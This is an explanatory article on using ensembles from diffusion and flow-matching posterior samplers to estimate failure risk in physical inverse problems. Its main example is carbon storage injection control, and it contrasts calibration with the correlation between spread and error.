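# Estimating risk from ensembles of generative posterior samples in physical inverse problems

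## Inverse problems and generative models that sample their solutions

An inverse problem is the task of inferring a hidden physical field from indirect, incomplete and noisy measurements. Geologists face one when they work out what the rock around a well is like from readings taken inside it. Structural engineers face one when they infer the stiffness inside a part from how far a few points on it move under load. Usually many fields fit the same measurements. Generative models, the family of neural networks best known for producing images, can produce many of these candidate fields, and engineers can then check how many of them lead to a bad outcome.

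### Two wells and 12,800 unknowns

Underground storage of carbon dioxide is one example. In *Function-Space Decoupled Diffusion for Forward and Inverse Modeling*, Ju, Yao and colleagues (2026) simulated thirty years of injection into a deep layer of rock whose pores hold salt water. The unknown was the rock's permeability, or how easily fluid passes through it, which varies from place to place. The data came from two wells, one at the injection point and one 491 metres away. Each well gave 64 readings, at different depths, of the share of the pore space that gas had filled. The researchers added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.04 to these readings. *PosteriorBench* (Yao, Hsu and colleagues, 2026), a set of test problems that includes this one, describes the grid as 64 cells deep and 200 cells outward from the well, so 128 readings have to constrain 12,800 unknown permeabilities.

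In symbols,

$$y = A(x) + \text{noise},$$

where $x$ is the field, $y$ is the list of measurements and $A$ is the forward model, the physical calculation that predicts the measurements a given field would produce. Here $A$ is a reservoir simulator. It tracks the flow of water and carbon dioxide through the rock and reads off the gas saturation at the two wells. Going from $x$ to $y$ is slow but routine.

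Going from $y$ back to $x$ is harder, because $A$ sends many fields to nearly the same readings. Rock far from both wells has little effect on them, and different arrangements of permeable channels can carry the gas past a well in much the same way. Noise widens the choice further, since a field whose predictions miss the data by no more than the noise remains a candidate. Ju and colleagues drew 2 million fields from a geological simulator and kept each one with a probability that fell as its mismatch with the readings grew. About 26,000 survived. (The rule was a lenient one: it averaged the squared mismatch over the 128 readings, where independent noise would call for the sum.)

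Averaging candidate solutions can produce an estimate that fits the data worse than the candidates do. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *GenAI4UQ*, use a toy problem in which $y = x^2$ plus a little noise and $x$ lies between −2 and 2. If the measured $y$ is 1, $x$ could be near 1 or near −1. The average of these two answers is 0, which predicts $y = 0$ and fits worse than either. Picking one of the two fits the data but hides the other. Siahkoohi, Aghazade and Gholami (2026), in *Dual-Space Posterior Sampling for Bayesian Inference in Constrained Inverse Problems*, warn that such single estimates encourage overconfident interpretations of the subsurface.

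### Prior, likelihood and posterior

The Bayesian approach gives a probability distribution over fields instead of a single field. It starts from the prior $p(x)$, the distribution over fields before anyone uses the measurements. In the carbon storage case, the prior comes from a geostatistical program that picks an average permeability between 10 and 500 millidarcies, a degree of variation, and typical distances over which the rock stays similar, then generates a random field with those properties.

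The likelihood $p(y \mid x)$ is the probability of the observed readings if the true field were $x$. For independent Gaussian noise with variance $\sigma^2$ it is proportional to

$$\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert y - A(x)\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

so evaluating it for a new field takes one run of the forward model. Bayes' rule combines the two:

$$p(x \mid y) = \frac{p(y \mid x)\,p(x)}{p(y)}.$$

The result is the posterior, the distribution over fields given the measurements. The denominator only makes the probabilities add up to one. It is an integral over every possible field, which is infeasible to compute with 12,800 unknowns, but most sampling methods don't need it.

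An example with one unknown number shows all the pieces. Let the prior for $x$ be $N(0,1)$, a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and let one measurement $y$ equal $x$ plus noise of variance 1. Multiplying prior by likelihood gives

$$\exp\left(-\frac{x^2}{2}\right)\exp\left(-\frac{(y-x)^2}{2}\right) \propto \exp\left(-\left(x-\frac{y}{2}\right)^2\right),$$

which is a Gaussian with mean $y/2$ and variance 1/2. The prior and the measurement are equally precise, so the answer falls halfway between them. If $y = 2$, the posterior is $N(1, 1/2)$, with a standard deviation of about 0.71, and $x$ lies between −0.39 and 2.39 with 95% probability. A correct sampler for this problem returns numbers with that mean and that spread. One that returned numbers tightly bunched around 1 would have the best estimate right and the uncertainty wrong.

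Sampling the posterior for real fields requires a numerical method. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) takes a random walk through the space of fields. At each step it proposes a change to the current field, runs the forward model, and accepts or rejects the change based on how it alters the posterior probability. In the long run, the walk visits fields in proportion to their posterior probability. Fan and colleagues put the usual number of model runs at hundreds of thousands to millions for each new set of observations. At ten minutes per run, 100,000 runs in sequence would take almost two years. The walk can also get stuck near one group of solutions when the posterior has several. Ensemble Kalman methods, which Ju and colleagues describe as the industry standard in reservoir engineering, require far less computation. They start with a set of fields from the prior, run the forward model on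 each, and use the correlations between fields and predicted readings to shift every field towards the data, often in several rounds. But the shift is only correct when the relationships are roughly linear and Gaussian, and it tends to blur the sharp boundaries between rock types that control where fluid flows.

### How a network turns noise into a field

A diffusion model learns to remove noise. Ho, Jain and Abbeel introduced the version that most later work builds on in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2020), and Lai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Principles of Diffusion Models*, derive it in detail. Training takes an example field $x$, a random step number $i$ between 1 and $L$, and Gaussian noise $z$, and mixes them:

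$$x_i = a_i\,x + \sqrt{1-a_i^2}\;z.$$

The factor $a_i$ falls from almost 1 at the first step to almost 0 at the last, where nothing of the field is left. A network $\epsilon_\phi$ receives the mixture and the step number and has to predict the noise, and training minimises the average of

$$\lVert \epsilon_\phi(x_i, i) - z \rVert^2.$$

Many combinations of field and noise give the same mixture, so the best possible prediction is an average over all of them.

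To generate a field, the sampler starts from pure noise $x_L$ and works backwards. At each step the network estimates the noise, and the sampler computes

$$x_{i-1} = \frac{1}{\alpha_i}\left(x_i - \frac{1-\alpha_i^2}{\sqrt{1-a_i^2}}\,\epsilon_\phi(x_i,i)\right) + \sigma_i\,\xi, \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{a_i}{a_{i-1}},$$

where $\xi$ is fresh noise and $\sigma_i$ a fixed size that shrinks towards the end. In effect each step estimates the clean field, moves slightly towards that estimate and adds back a little randomness. The early estimates are blurry averages and settle only the large structure, while the later ones fill in detail. The original method typically takes 1,000 steps. It cannot simply take fewer, bigger ones, because the formula treats each backward step as Gaussian, and that is accurate only when the step removes a small amount of noise.

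Flow matching replaces this random sequence with a smooth path. In the simplest recipe of Lipman, Havasi and colleagues (2024), in *Flow Matching Guide and Code*, training pairs a noise sample $z$ with an example field $x$ and joins them by a straight line:

$$x_t = (1-t)\,z + t\,x, \qquad 0 \le t \le 1.$$

A point moving along this line has the constant velocity $x - z$. A network $v_\theta$ receives the position and the time and has to predict that velocity, so the training loss is the average, over random times, noise samples and fields, of

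$$\lVert v_\theta(x_t, t) - (x - z) \rVert^2.$$

To generate a sample, we draw a new $z$ and solve the differential equation $dx_t/dt = v_\theta(x_t, t)$ from $t=0$ to $t=1$. The usual solver is Euler's method, which repeats $x_{t+h} = x_t + h\,v_\theta(x_t,t)$ with a small step $h$, such as $h = 0.02$ for fifty steps.

When the network is fitted to velocities on individual lines, it can only learn the average velocity where lines from different pairs cross. Lipman and colleagues show that this average still yields the right distribution, because the loss has the same gradients as a loss against the true velocity field, which carries the whole noise distribution into the distribution of fields. However, *Optimal Transport Flow Matching by Design* (2026) explains that the averaging makes the generated paths curved even though every training path was straight, and curved paths need more solver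 steps.

The Gaussian example shows how much the number of solver steps can matter. With $y=2$ the target is $N(1, 1/2)$, and the exact average velocity at $t=0$ is $1-x$. A single Euler step of length 1 therefore sends every starting point to $x + (1-x) = 1$, so the samples have zero standard deviation. The standard deviation rises to 0.33 with two steps, 0.62 with ten and 0.69 with fifty, against a true value of 0.71. The mean is correct in every case and the velocity field is exact, so the error in the spread comes entirely from the solver.

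### Amortised and guided samplers

A network that trains on example fields alone generates fields from the prior. The measurements can enter in two ways.

An amortised sampler takes the measurements $y$ as an input. The velocity network becomes $v_\theta(x_t, t, y)$ and the loss stays the same, but training now needs pairs of fields and measurements. To make each pair, researchers draw a field from the prior, run the forward model on it and add noise to get $y$. They repeat this thousands of times. The sampler is called amortised because these simulations are run once and shared by all later uses. For any given $y$, the network averages only over fields that could have produced it, so the flow ends in the posterior instead of the prior. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *PIS*, built such a sampler for groundwater flow, wave propagation and the stiffness of structures, with data sets of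 5,000 simulated examples. Once trained, it needs 50 runs of the neural network per sample and no forward-model runs.

A guided sampler keeps the prior and the physics apart. Its network trains on fields alone, without measurements, and the forward model comes in while each sample is being generated. The method rests on Bayes' rule in logarithmic form,

$$\nabla \log p(x \mid y) = \nabla \log p(x) + \nabla \log p(y \mid x).$$

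These gradients point towards more probable fields. A diffusion network already supplies the first term on the right at every noise level, because its noise estimate is that gradient up to a known factor. The second term has to come from the forward model. Chang, Duan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Provable Diffusion Posterior Sampling for Bayesian Inversion* that the likelihood of the readings has no closed form when the field is still partly noise, as it is midway through generation. Most guided samplers therefore approximate it.

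The sampler of Ju and colleagues repeats this cycle 500 times for each sample:

1. The prior network estimates the clean field, and the sampler takes a denoising step, usually with a second network evaluation to correct it.
2. The network estimates the clean field again from the new position.
3. A surrogate, a second neural network that imitates the reservoir simulator, predicts the readings at the two wells for that estimate.
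4. The sampler computes how the squared mismatch with the real readings changes as the noisy field changes, and moves the field a little in the direction that reduces it.

The last step requires a forward model with derivatives, which many reservoir simulators do not provide. Ju and colleagues therefore trained the surrogate on 12,000 simulated pairs, so their guided sampler also required many simulations. Guidance is more flexible, however. If an operator adds a well or replaces a sensor with a less noisy one, only the mismatch term changes, and the prior network needs no retraining. An amortised sampler can handle such changes only if its training covered them. Yang and colleagues trained theirs on random sensor layouts, and it accepts as few as 12 sensors in arbitrary positions.

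### Samples, ensembles and what they cost

Each sample is a complete field. In the carbon storage case, it gives a permeability for each of the 12,800 cells, which is enough detail to run through a simulator. It is one possible state of the rock, not necessarily the most likely one. An ensemble is a set of samples for the same measurements, each generated from its own random starting noise. Yang and colleagues use 200 samples, and Ju and colleagues use 1,024. The samples do not depend on one another, so a computer can generate them in parallel, unlike the steps of an MCMC walk, which must run in order.

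The number of network evaluations per sample varies widely. *Mean Flows for One-step Generative Modeling* (2025) presents a method designed to need only one. Ordinary flow matching often needs 10 to 100, according to *Synergizing Transport-Based Generative Models and Latent Geometry for Stochastic Closure Modeling* (2026). On the carbon storage task in PosteriorBench, the amortised flow sampler FunDiff took 100 steps per sample and finished in 1.5 minutes, while the guided sampler DiffusionPDE took 2,000 steps and 34 minutes.

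Published comparisons of computation need some care, because one sampling step can take more than one network evaluation. Ju and colleagues count 1,024 samples times 500 steps as 512,000 evaluations, and compare this with the 2 million surrogate runs behind their 26,000 accepted fields, a fourfold reduction. But their algorithm calls the prior network up to three times per step and also runs the surrogate. The two totals also cover very different numbers of samples. The accept-or-reject method used about 77 surrogate runs for each field it kept, so 1,024 fields would have taken roughly 79,000 runs, well below the guided sampler's 512,000 steps. A stricter acceptance rule would keep far fewer fields and could again make the guided sampler the more efficient method.

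Forward-model runs add a separate computational load, usually the larger one when the forward model is a full simulator. An amortised sampler needs these runs before training, while a guided sampler needs them, or a surrogate's approximation of them, at every step. Both may need more runs after sampling, because the peak pressure that concerns a storage operator has to be computed from each permeability field. For an ensemble of 1,000 fields, that takes another 1,000 runs of the simulator or its surrogate.

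## How an ensemble becomes a risk estimate and a decision

Operators ask about actions, and a set of permeability fields does not answer them directly. The question might be whether injection can continue at its present rate for another year without cracking the cap rock, the sealing layer above the stored gas. Getting from the ensemble to an answer takes four steps:

1. Draw $N$ samples $x_1, \dots, x_N$ from the posterior.
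2. Run each sample through a simulator, or a surrogate, that predicts what the planned action $a$ will do.
3. Compute the quantity of interest $Q_n = Q(x_n, a)$ from each run, for example the highest pressure in the rock.
4. Count the runs in which $Q_n$ exceeds the safety limit $c$, and divide by $N$.

The forward model $A$ predicts readings that sensors have already taken, whereas the simulation in step 2 predicts the future under a choice that is still open. (One program often does both jobs.) The resulting fraction estimates the failure probability,

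$$p_f(a) = P\big(Q(x,a) > c \mid y\big) \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[Q_n > c],$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. This is a case of a general rule that Siahkoohi and colleagues set out: the average of a function over the samples approaches its posterior average as $N$ grows. The rule holds in any number of dimensions, so a field with 12,800 unknowns does not by itself call for more samples than a field with ten.

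### Four summaries of the same ensemble

A failure count ignores how far each failure goes past the limit. Suppose the rock fractures at 30 megapascals (MPa) and damage costs $10 million for each MPa above that limit. An operator compares two injection plans, with 100 samples for each. Under both plans, three samples exceed the limit, two peak at 29.9 MPa, one peaks at 29.8 MPa and the rest stay lower. The three failures reach 30.1 MPa under plan A and 35 MPa under plan B.

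| Summary of the 100 samples | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Failure probability | 3% | 3% |
| 95% quantile | 29.8 MPa | 29.8 MPa |
| CVaR at 95% | 30.02 MPa | 32.96 MPa |
| Expected loss | $30,000 | $1.5 million |

To get the quantile, sort the results from lowest to highest, $Q_{(1)} \le \dots \le Q_{(N)}$. The $\alpha$-quantile is the value that a share $\alpha$ of the samples does not exceed,

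$$q_\alpha \approx Q_{(\alpha N)},$$

with $\alpha N$ rounded up if it is not a whole number. Here it is the 95th value. CVaR, short for conditional value at risk, is the average of the results beyond that point. When $\alpha N$ is a whole number,

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha \approx \frac{1}{(1-\alpha)N}\sum_{n > \alpha N} Q_{(n)},$$

which in the example averages the worst five samples. Expected loss requires a function $L$ that gives the loss for each outcome, and then averages it over the whole ensemble:

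$$\mathbb{E}[L \mid y] \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} L(Q_n).$$

A regulator who caps the chance of fracturing needs the failure probability. An engineer who has to size something, such as a well's pressure rating, needs a quantile. The 95% quantile, for example, is the capacity that would suffice in 95% of cases. The two impose the same condition, since at most 5% of the samples exceed $c$ exactly when the 95% quantile is no higher than $c$. *Optimal Control of Dynamic Gas Networks Using Gaussian Processes with Chance-Constraint Reformulation* (2026) uses this equivalence to keep pipeline pressures within bounds. The uncertainty there lies in a statistical model of how the network responds, and it is Gaussian after a transformation. The condition then becomes $\mu - z\sigma \ge 0$, which means the expected safety margin $\mu$ must be at least $z$ standard deviations, with $z = 1.64$ for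 a tolerance of 5%.

Requiring only that the average outcome stay within the limit is much weaker than limiting the probability of a violation. *Goal-driven Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design for Robust Decision-Making Under Model Uncertainty* (2026) points out that constraints that hold at the posterior mean do not control this probability. For example, if the outcomes are spread symmetrically around the limit, their average meets it but half the samples violate it.

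Expected loss suits decisions where money can compensate for a failure and the operator faces many similar decisions. Plan B's expected loss is $1.47 million higher, but it would still be the better choice on this measure if it earned $2 million more. CVaR suits an operator whom a single bad outcome could ruin, and it would penalize plan B heavily. *A two-stage stochastic programming framework for oil and gas exploration well portfolio* (2026) applies CVaR to choosing exploration wells. Using the results of the first wells to update the estimated chances of success at later ones cut the mean CVaR loss by 6.68% and raised the expected net present value by 1.63%.

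A limit on CVaR is stricter than a limit on failure probability at the same level. Plan A fails in three of 100 samples, so it meets a 5% limit on failure probability. But its worst five samples average 30.02 MPa, slightly above the fracture pressure, so it fails the CVaR limit.

Some planners combine these measures. For radiotherapy, *Toward Actionable Digital Twins for Radiation-Based Imaging and Therapy* (2026) proposes choosing the treatment with the lowest expected cost, subject to several safety constraints, where each constraint $j$ must hold in at least a share $1-\alpha_j$ of the samples. Because each constraint has its own limit, the chance that a treatment breaks at least one of them can be considerably higher than any single $\alpha_j$.

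### Why a map of uncertainty cannot replace the count

Researchers often present an ensemble as a map of the variance or standard deviation in each cell. Siahkoohi and colleagues describe this as uncertainty in its "most rudimentary form". The map shows where the data constrain the rock, but it leaves out how the cells vary together, and the risk can depend mostly on this joint variation.

Suppose a barrier has ten cells, each of which leaks with probability 1%. If the cells leak independently, the probability of at least one leak is $1 - 0.99^{10}$, or 9.6%. If they all leak together, it is 1%. The variance in every cell is $0.01 \times 0.99 = 0.0099$ in both cases, so the two variance maps are identical. Samples of the whole barrier do distinguish the cases, because among 1,000 of them, about 96 would contain a leak if the cells are independent and about 10 if they leak together.

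Multiplying the cell-by-cell probabilities, which assumes the cells are independent, can also make a real risk look negligible. If the same ten cells lie one behind another, gas escapes only if all of them leak. The probability of escape is still 1% if they fail together, but $10^{-20}$ if they are independent.

Rock does fail in this joint way, because permeable material often forms connected channels. In *An uncertainty-aware Digital Shadow for underground multimodal CO2 storage monitoring*, Gahlot, Orozco and colleagues (2024) simulated injection into two permeability fields consistent with the same seismic survey. The CO2 stayed well within the storage complex in one field but escaped in the other because of a streak of highly permeable rock. A variance map could show high uncertainty along the streak, but not whether the permeable cells connect in any one sample.

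The remedy is to reduce each sample to one number before counting failures. If failure means excessive pressure anywhere, that number should be the maximum pressure over all cells in the sample. The gas-network controller similarly takes the smallest safety margin over all nodes and the whole day, so one constraint covers every node and time.

This works only if the samples have realistic correlations. *Scalable High-Dimensional Bayesian Field Reconstruction with Finite Elements*, by Nitzler, Koutsourelakis and colleagues (2026), describes inferring a permeability field with more than 400,000 unknowns. They warn that approximations restricted to short-range correlations produce rough, noisy samples. Such roughness could break up the long channels that a leak depends on.

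### From a digital shadow to a digital twin

A digital twin is a virtual copy of a physical system that exchanges information with it in both directions. Chen, Tsai and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification for Real-Time Decision-Making in Digital Twins*, distinguish it from two simpler arrangements. In a digital model, people transfer the data by hand. In a digital shadow, measurements update the virtual copy automatically, but nothing returns to the physical system unless a person intervenes. In a digital twin, predictions lead to actions that change the system, and new measurements then show the effect. Much of what is called a digital twin does not meet this definition. Chen and colleagues cite an earlier review in which fewer than 10% of digital twin studies demonstrated feedback from the virtual copy to the physical system.

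A group at Georgia Tech has worked on both for carbon storage. The group calls the system that compared the two permeability fields a digital shadow, because it monitors the gas but does not yet support control. The group had already tried out control in March 2024, when Gahlot, Li and colleagues used an ensemble to choose an injection rate in *A Digital Twin for Geological Carbon Storage with Controlled Injectivity*.

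That study estimated the state of the reservoir, meaning its gas saturation and pressure everywhere, at the third in a series of surveys. The group retrained its amortised sampler for each survey. To make the training pairs, the group took samples from the previous posterior, simulated each one forward to the time of the new survey, and simulated the seismic images or well readings that each new state would produce.

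The group drew 128 states this way and paired each with a permeability field from the prior. The time-lapse data had therefore informed the starting pressures but not the permeability used to simulate the later gas flow. A sample could combine a pressure pattern with rock that would never have produced it, which could make the failure probability too high or too low, depending on the site.

### Choosing the injection rate

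Instead of testing one rate on all the samples, the group searched for the highest safe rate in each. For a sample with state $x_3$ and permeability $K$, it solved

$$\max_q \; q\,\Delta t \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{pressure in } x_4 < p_{\max}, \qquad x_4 = \mathcal{M}(x_3, K; q).$$

Here $q$ is the injection rate, $\Delta t$ the time until the next survey, $\mathcal{M}$ the flow simulator and $x_4$ the state it predicts for that survey. The fracture pressure $p_{\max}$ varies with depth. Each solution $q_n^*$ lies close to the rate at which sample $n$ would fracture, and the group treated it as that rate. Injecting faster raises the pressure, so the failure probability at any planned rate $q$ is roughly the share of samples whose critical rate is lower:

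$$p_f(q) \approx \frac{1}{128}\sum_{n=1}^{128}\mathbf{1}[q_n^* < q].$$

One optimisation per sample gives the whole curve of risk against injection rate. Each optimisation takes several simulator runs, but counting failures directly would take another 128 runs for every rate the operator wanted to consider.

Plotted against the rate, this count rises in steps of 1/128, or 0.78%. To smooth it, the group used kernel density estimation, which places a small bump on each critical rate and adds up the bumps. The smoothed failure probability $\hat p$ at a given rate is the share of the total area to the left of that rate. The group then drew a 95% confidence band around $\hat p$ using the standard formula for a proportion, $\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/128}$.

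At the initial rate of 0.0500 cubic metres per second, the smoothed failure probability was 32.59%, with a band from 24.47% to 40.71%. This was close to the direct count, in which 43 of the 128 samples fractured, or 33.6%. The group set a target of 1% and chose the rate at which the upper edge of the band meets that target. That rate was 0.0387 cubic metres per second, a cut of 23%. At the new rate, one of the 128 samples fractured, which is weak statistical evidence for a risk below 1%.

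For the upper edge of the band to equal 1%, $\hat p$ has to be about 0.2%, a quarter of the smallest nonzero failure rate possible with 128 samples. Few critical rates fall in that region, so the height of the curve there depends heavily on the width of the smoothing bumps, and wider bumps would have led to a lower injection rate. The final failure count also appears to come from the ensemble used to set the rate. If so, the drop from 43 failures to one confirms that the optimisation worked on those samples, and a fresh ensemble would have been a better test.

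### Work since 2024

*Risk-Aware Injectivity Control for Energy Storage* (Li, Gahlot and Herrmann, 2025) is the most direct successor. It uses model predictive control, which plans several steps ahead and revises the plan as it goes, to choose the injection rate. The controller optimises a trajectory of injection rates for each posterior sample, combines the results into a smoothed curve with confidence bands, much as before, and picks the largest rate whose upper confidence bound meets the target risk.

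The same study compares a limit on failure probability with a limit on CVaR. An optimiser that follows gradients cannot use a raw failure count, because the count stays flat and then jumps. Li and colleagues replaced the jump with a logistic curve, which rises gradually from 0 to 1 around the limit. For CVaR they used the formula of Rockafellar and Uryasev,

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha = \min_t \left\{ t + \frac{1}{(1-\alpha)N}\sum_{n=1}^N \max(Q_n - t,\, 0)\right\},$$

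which gives the average of the worst samples without sorting them. They found that the limit on failure probability was the more conservative of the two, and that its results changed more when they adjusted its parameters.

That ordering is surprising because, with the same pressure limit and tail level, the CVaR condition is the stricter one, as plan A showed. The difference presumably comes from the settings or the approximations. The logistic curve is one possible cause, because it counts a sample just below the limit as a partial failure.

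Other work by the group improves the posterior that such decisions would depend on. *Advancing Geological Carbon Storage Monitoring with 3D Digital Shadow Technology* (Gahlot, Orozco and Herrmann, 2025) extends the shadow to three dimensions, using a grid of 128 cells per side and 128 posterior samples, but only for monitoring. Pressure, which decisions about fracturing depend on, is harder to infer than saturation. *Improving reservoir state estimation in Digital Twins Using Angle-Gather Conditioning* (Gahlot and Herrmann) scores estimates of both in a simulated two-dimensional case by structural similarity, where 1 is a perfect match. Saturation scored 0.95, while pressure scored 0.56 with ordinary seismic images and 0.64 with images that preserve how reflections change with angle.

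*Multimodal Auto-regressive Transformer Surrogate for Modeling Variable Operations and Quantifying Uncertainty* (Han and Durlofsky, Stanford, 2026) addresses step 2 of the procedure, predicting the effect of an action. Its surrogate takes the injection rates and the depths at which each well is open to the rock as inputs, so it can be used to compare several plans. Most earlier surrogates assumed one fixed way of operating the wells. The surrogate was trained on 4,000 full simulations of a faulted site with two injection wells. Median errors were between 0.2% and 5% for quantities such as the total mass injected and the area the gas covers. The posterior samples came from MCMC, which is practical here because the surrogate replaces the simulator.

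Their wells also have a pressure cap, set 50% above the initial pressure to stay well below the fracturing pressure. When a well reaches the cap, the simulator holds the pressure constant instead of the injection rate, so the site may take in less than the planned 100 million tonnes over fifty years. The cap therefore replaces part of the fracturing risk with a risk of storing less CO2 than planned, and the ensemble has to cover both.

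*Recurrent Transformer U-Net Surrogate for Flow Modeling and Data Assimilation* (2025) uses posterior samples to derive distributions for the gas footprint and the volume that leaks into higher aquifers. These distributions were narrowest when the monitoring wells measured both pressure and saturation. *Prediction of Fault Slip Tendency in CO2 Storage using Data-space Inversion* (2026) uses the ratio of the stress along a fault to the effective stress pressing it shut to estimate how close the fault is to slipping after fifty years. In one test, most posterior predictions of this ratio fell between 0.53 and 0.58, close to the true values. The paper suggests that such results might lead an operator to change the injection rates or timetable.

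An ensemble can also help decide what to measure next. *Bayesian Full-waveform Monitoring of CO2 Storage with Fluid-flow Priors via Generative Modeling* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combined a generative prior with MCMC and used the posterior spread to find where further seismic data would most reduce the ambiguity.

The Georgia Tech digital twin has so far controlled only simulated reservoirs. Its latest summary, *Context- and uncertainty-aware Digital Twin for the Optimization of Underground Storage Operations* (Gahlot, Li and colleagues, 2026), describes optimising injection schedules while taking the risk of fracturing into account, and cites realistic numerical simulations as validation.

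### The argument from few failures to a safe action

Cutting the injection rate until one sample in 128 fractures, and then going ahead, relies on an argument with four premises:

1. The samples follow the posterior.
2. The prior and the forward model describe the real site.
3. There are enough samples to resolve the limit.
4. The quantity computed is the one that matters.

Therefore, if few enough samples fail, the action is safe enough.

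Small errors in the spread of the samples can cause large errors in the failure probability. Suppose the true posterior for peak pressure is Gaussian, with a mean of 27 MPa and a standard deviation of 1.3 MPa. The probability of exceeding 30 MPa is then about 1%. A sampler with the right mean but a spread 20% too narrow would give 0.2%, and drawing more samples would reduce the noise in that estimate without correcting the error.

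Even a perfect sampler can mislead, because the posterior it samples is correct only for the assumed prior and physics. If the real rock contains channels that the prior never generates, no sample will show a leak through one. The physical model also includes assumptions about how the state of the rock affects its seismic response. Gahlot, Li and Herrmann (2025) caution in *Optimizing CO2 Storage Monitoring with Enhanced Rock Physics Modeling* that a digital twin's networks may give wrong estimates of pressure and saturation when such assumptions fail.

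The choice of quantity is partly a question for engineers and regulators. In *Machine learning cannot decarbonise the subsurface until it can be audited*, Menke, Elsheikh and colleagues (2026) propose a checklist for machine learning in underground projects. Its first item is to name the operational or regulatory quantity that the output informs. They cite the geothermal project at Pohang in South Korea, where fluid injection triggered a magnitude 5.5 earthquake in 2017. A risk estimate based only on breaches of the cap rock could have shown no failures at such a site, no matter how accurate the ensemble's pressures were.

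"Safe enough" also depends on a tolerance, such as the 1% in the Georgia Tech study, that cannot be derived from an ensemble. A 1% chance of fracturing might be acceptable for a remote offshore store and unacceptable beneath a town. A stricter tolerance also makes the premises harder to meet, since a limit of one in 10,000 requires far more samples than a limit of one in ten, and a sampler that is accurate much further into the tail.

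## What calibration means, and what agreement between spread and error shows

For a field with thousands of unknowns, nobody can check directly that the samples follow the posterior. Researchers can check calibration, which is agreement between the probabilities a sampler states and the frequencies with which the events occur. Let $\hat p(y)$ be the share of a large ensemble in which some event $E$ happens, such as the pressure passing its limit. The sampler is calibrated for that event if

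$$P\big(E \mid \hat p(y) = p\big) = p \quad \text{for every } p.$$

If risk estimates are calibrated, about 1% of the cases assigned a 1% risk should end in failure. The probability is defined over many cases, each with its own true field drawn from the prior and its own noisy measurements.

Coverage is the corresponding property of regions. If a sampler assigns 95% probability to an interval, the interval should contain the true value in 95% of cases. Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026), in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, call a sampler overconfident when the truth falls inside its stated regions less often than it should. If the truth falls inside more often, the sampler is underconfident. They add that coverage can be right at one level and wrong at others, so correct 95% intervals do not guarantee correct probabilities for rare failures.

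### Calibration, accuracy and sharpness

Accuracy is how close the best estimate is to the truth. Sharpness is how narrow the spread is, whether or not the truth lies inside it. The Gaussian example from the first section, with prior $N(0,1)$ and posterior $N(y/2, 1/2)$, shows that calibration differs from both.

| Sampler | Draws from | Typical error of its mean | Stated standard deviation | Coverage of its 95% interval |
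|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | $N(y/2,\ 0.5)$ | 0.71 | 0.71 | 95% |
| Overconfident | $N(y/2,\ 0.01)$ | 0.71 | 0.10 | 22% |
| Ignores the data | $N(0,\ 1)$ | 1.00 | 1.00 | 95% |

The overconfident sampler is as accurate as the correct one and seven times sharper, but its 95% interval misses the true value in 78% of cases.

The sampler that ignores the data is perfectly calibrated but nearly useless. Suppose failure means $x > 2$. The sampler puts the risk at 2.3% every time, and over many cases 2.3% do fail, but after a measurement of $y=3$ the correct answer is 24%. Forecasters therefore ask for more than calibration. *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (2022) gives the usual rule, to make the forecast as sharp as possible subject to calibration, which comes from the statistician Tilmann Gneiting and co-workers.

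### The Physical Inversion Solver

Papers on generative samplers often support their uncertainty estimates with a different statistic, the correlation between spread and error. The Physical Inversion Solver (PIS), the amortised sampler that Yang and colleagues released in December 2025, is a clear example. Its three simulated tasks work as follows:

- **Groundwater.** The unknown is how easily water passes through an aquifer 192 metres square. Each sensor gives one reading of the water level and 20 of a contaminant's concentration, spread over 1,000 days.
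- **Waves.** The unknown is the local wavenumber, which depends on the material, and the sensors record the wave passing through it.
- **Structures.** A block contains inclusions five times as stiff as the material around them. A press squeezes it by 1%, and sensors record how far points on it move.

Each field has 64 × 64 pixels, or 4,096 unknowns, and the main tests use 12 to 64 sensors. Twelve sensors cover 0.3% of the pixels. In the structural task, cutting the sensors from 64 to 12 raised the typical error about tenfold, from 0.066 to 0.679, so a calibrated spread matters most when there are few sensors.

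Each ensemble of 200 samples took 10,000 network evaluations. Yang and colleagues compared the ensemble's spread with the error at each pixel and found correlations from 0.36 to 0.85. Under the heading "Calibration and Reliability", they conclude that the variance is "a reliable proxy for true predictive risk".

That conclusion needs evidence about the size of the spread, which correlation doesn't provide. The text of the paper and its seven appendices describes no coverage test, and the appendix section on uncertainty consists of figures. The training method is a small additional reason to want such a test. Besides the usual flow-matching loss, it penalises variance in the predicted velocities, with a weight of 0.001. The main text describes this as variance between sensor layouts for the same field, and the appendix as variance across a training batch. Either form pulls the network away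 from the average velocity that leads to the posterior, though probably only slightly at that weight.

Yang and colleagues warn in their impact statement that overconfidence in safety-critical uses could lead to bad decisions, such as failing to detect structural damage, and they urge practitioners to consult the uncertainty estimates first. But if the sampler is overconfident, those estimates are too low.

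Other authors also use the word "calibration" loosely. Taufik and Alkhalifah (2025), in *Diffusion Model-Based Posterior Sampling in Full Waveform Inversion*, use it for high uncertainty in poorly illuminated parts of a seismic survey. The image-restoration sampler that Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) describe in *What Do Flow-Based Inverse Solvers Approximate?* reached correlations of 0.53 to 0.76, similar to those of PIS. But they avoid the word "calibrated" because establishing calibration would take a coverage-based test.

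### Rescaling the spread leaves the correlation unchanged

Let $\sigma_j$ be the spread at pixel $j$ and $|e_j|$ the size of the error there. Multiply every spread by the same positive factor $c$. The covariance with the error and the standard deviation of the spreads both grow by $c$, so the factor cancels:

$$\mathrm{corr}(c\sigma, |e|) = \frac{c\,\mathrm{cov}(\sigma, |e|)}{c\,\mathrm{sd}(\sigma)\,\mathrm{sd}(|e|)} = \mathrm{corr}(\sigma, |e|).$$

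If PIS had reported spreads ten times smaller at every pixel, its correlations would still have run from 0.36 to 0.85.

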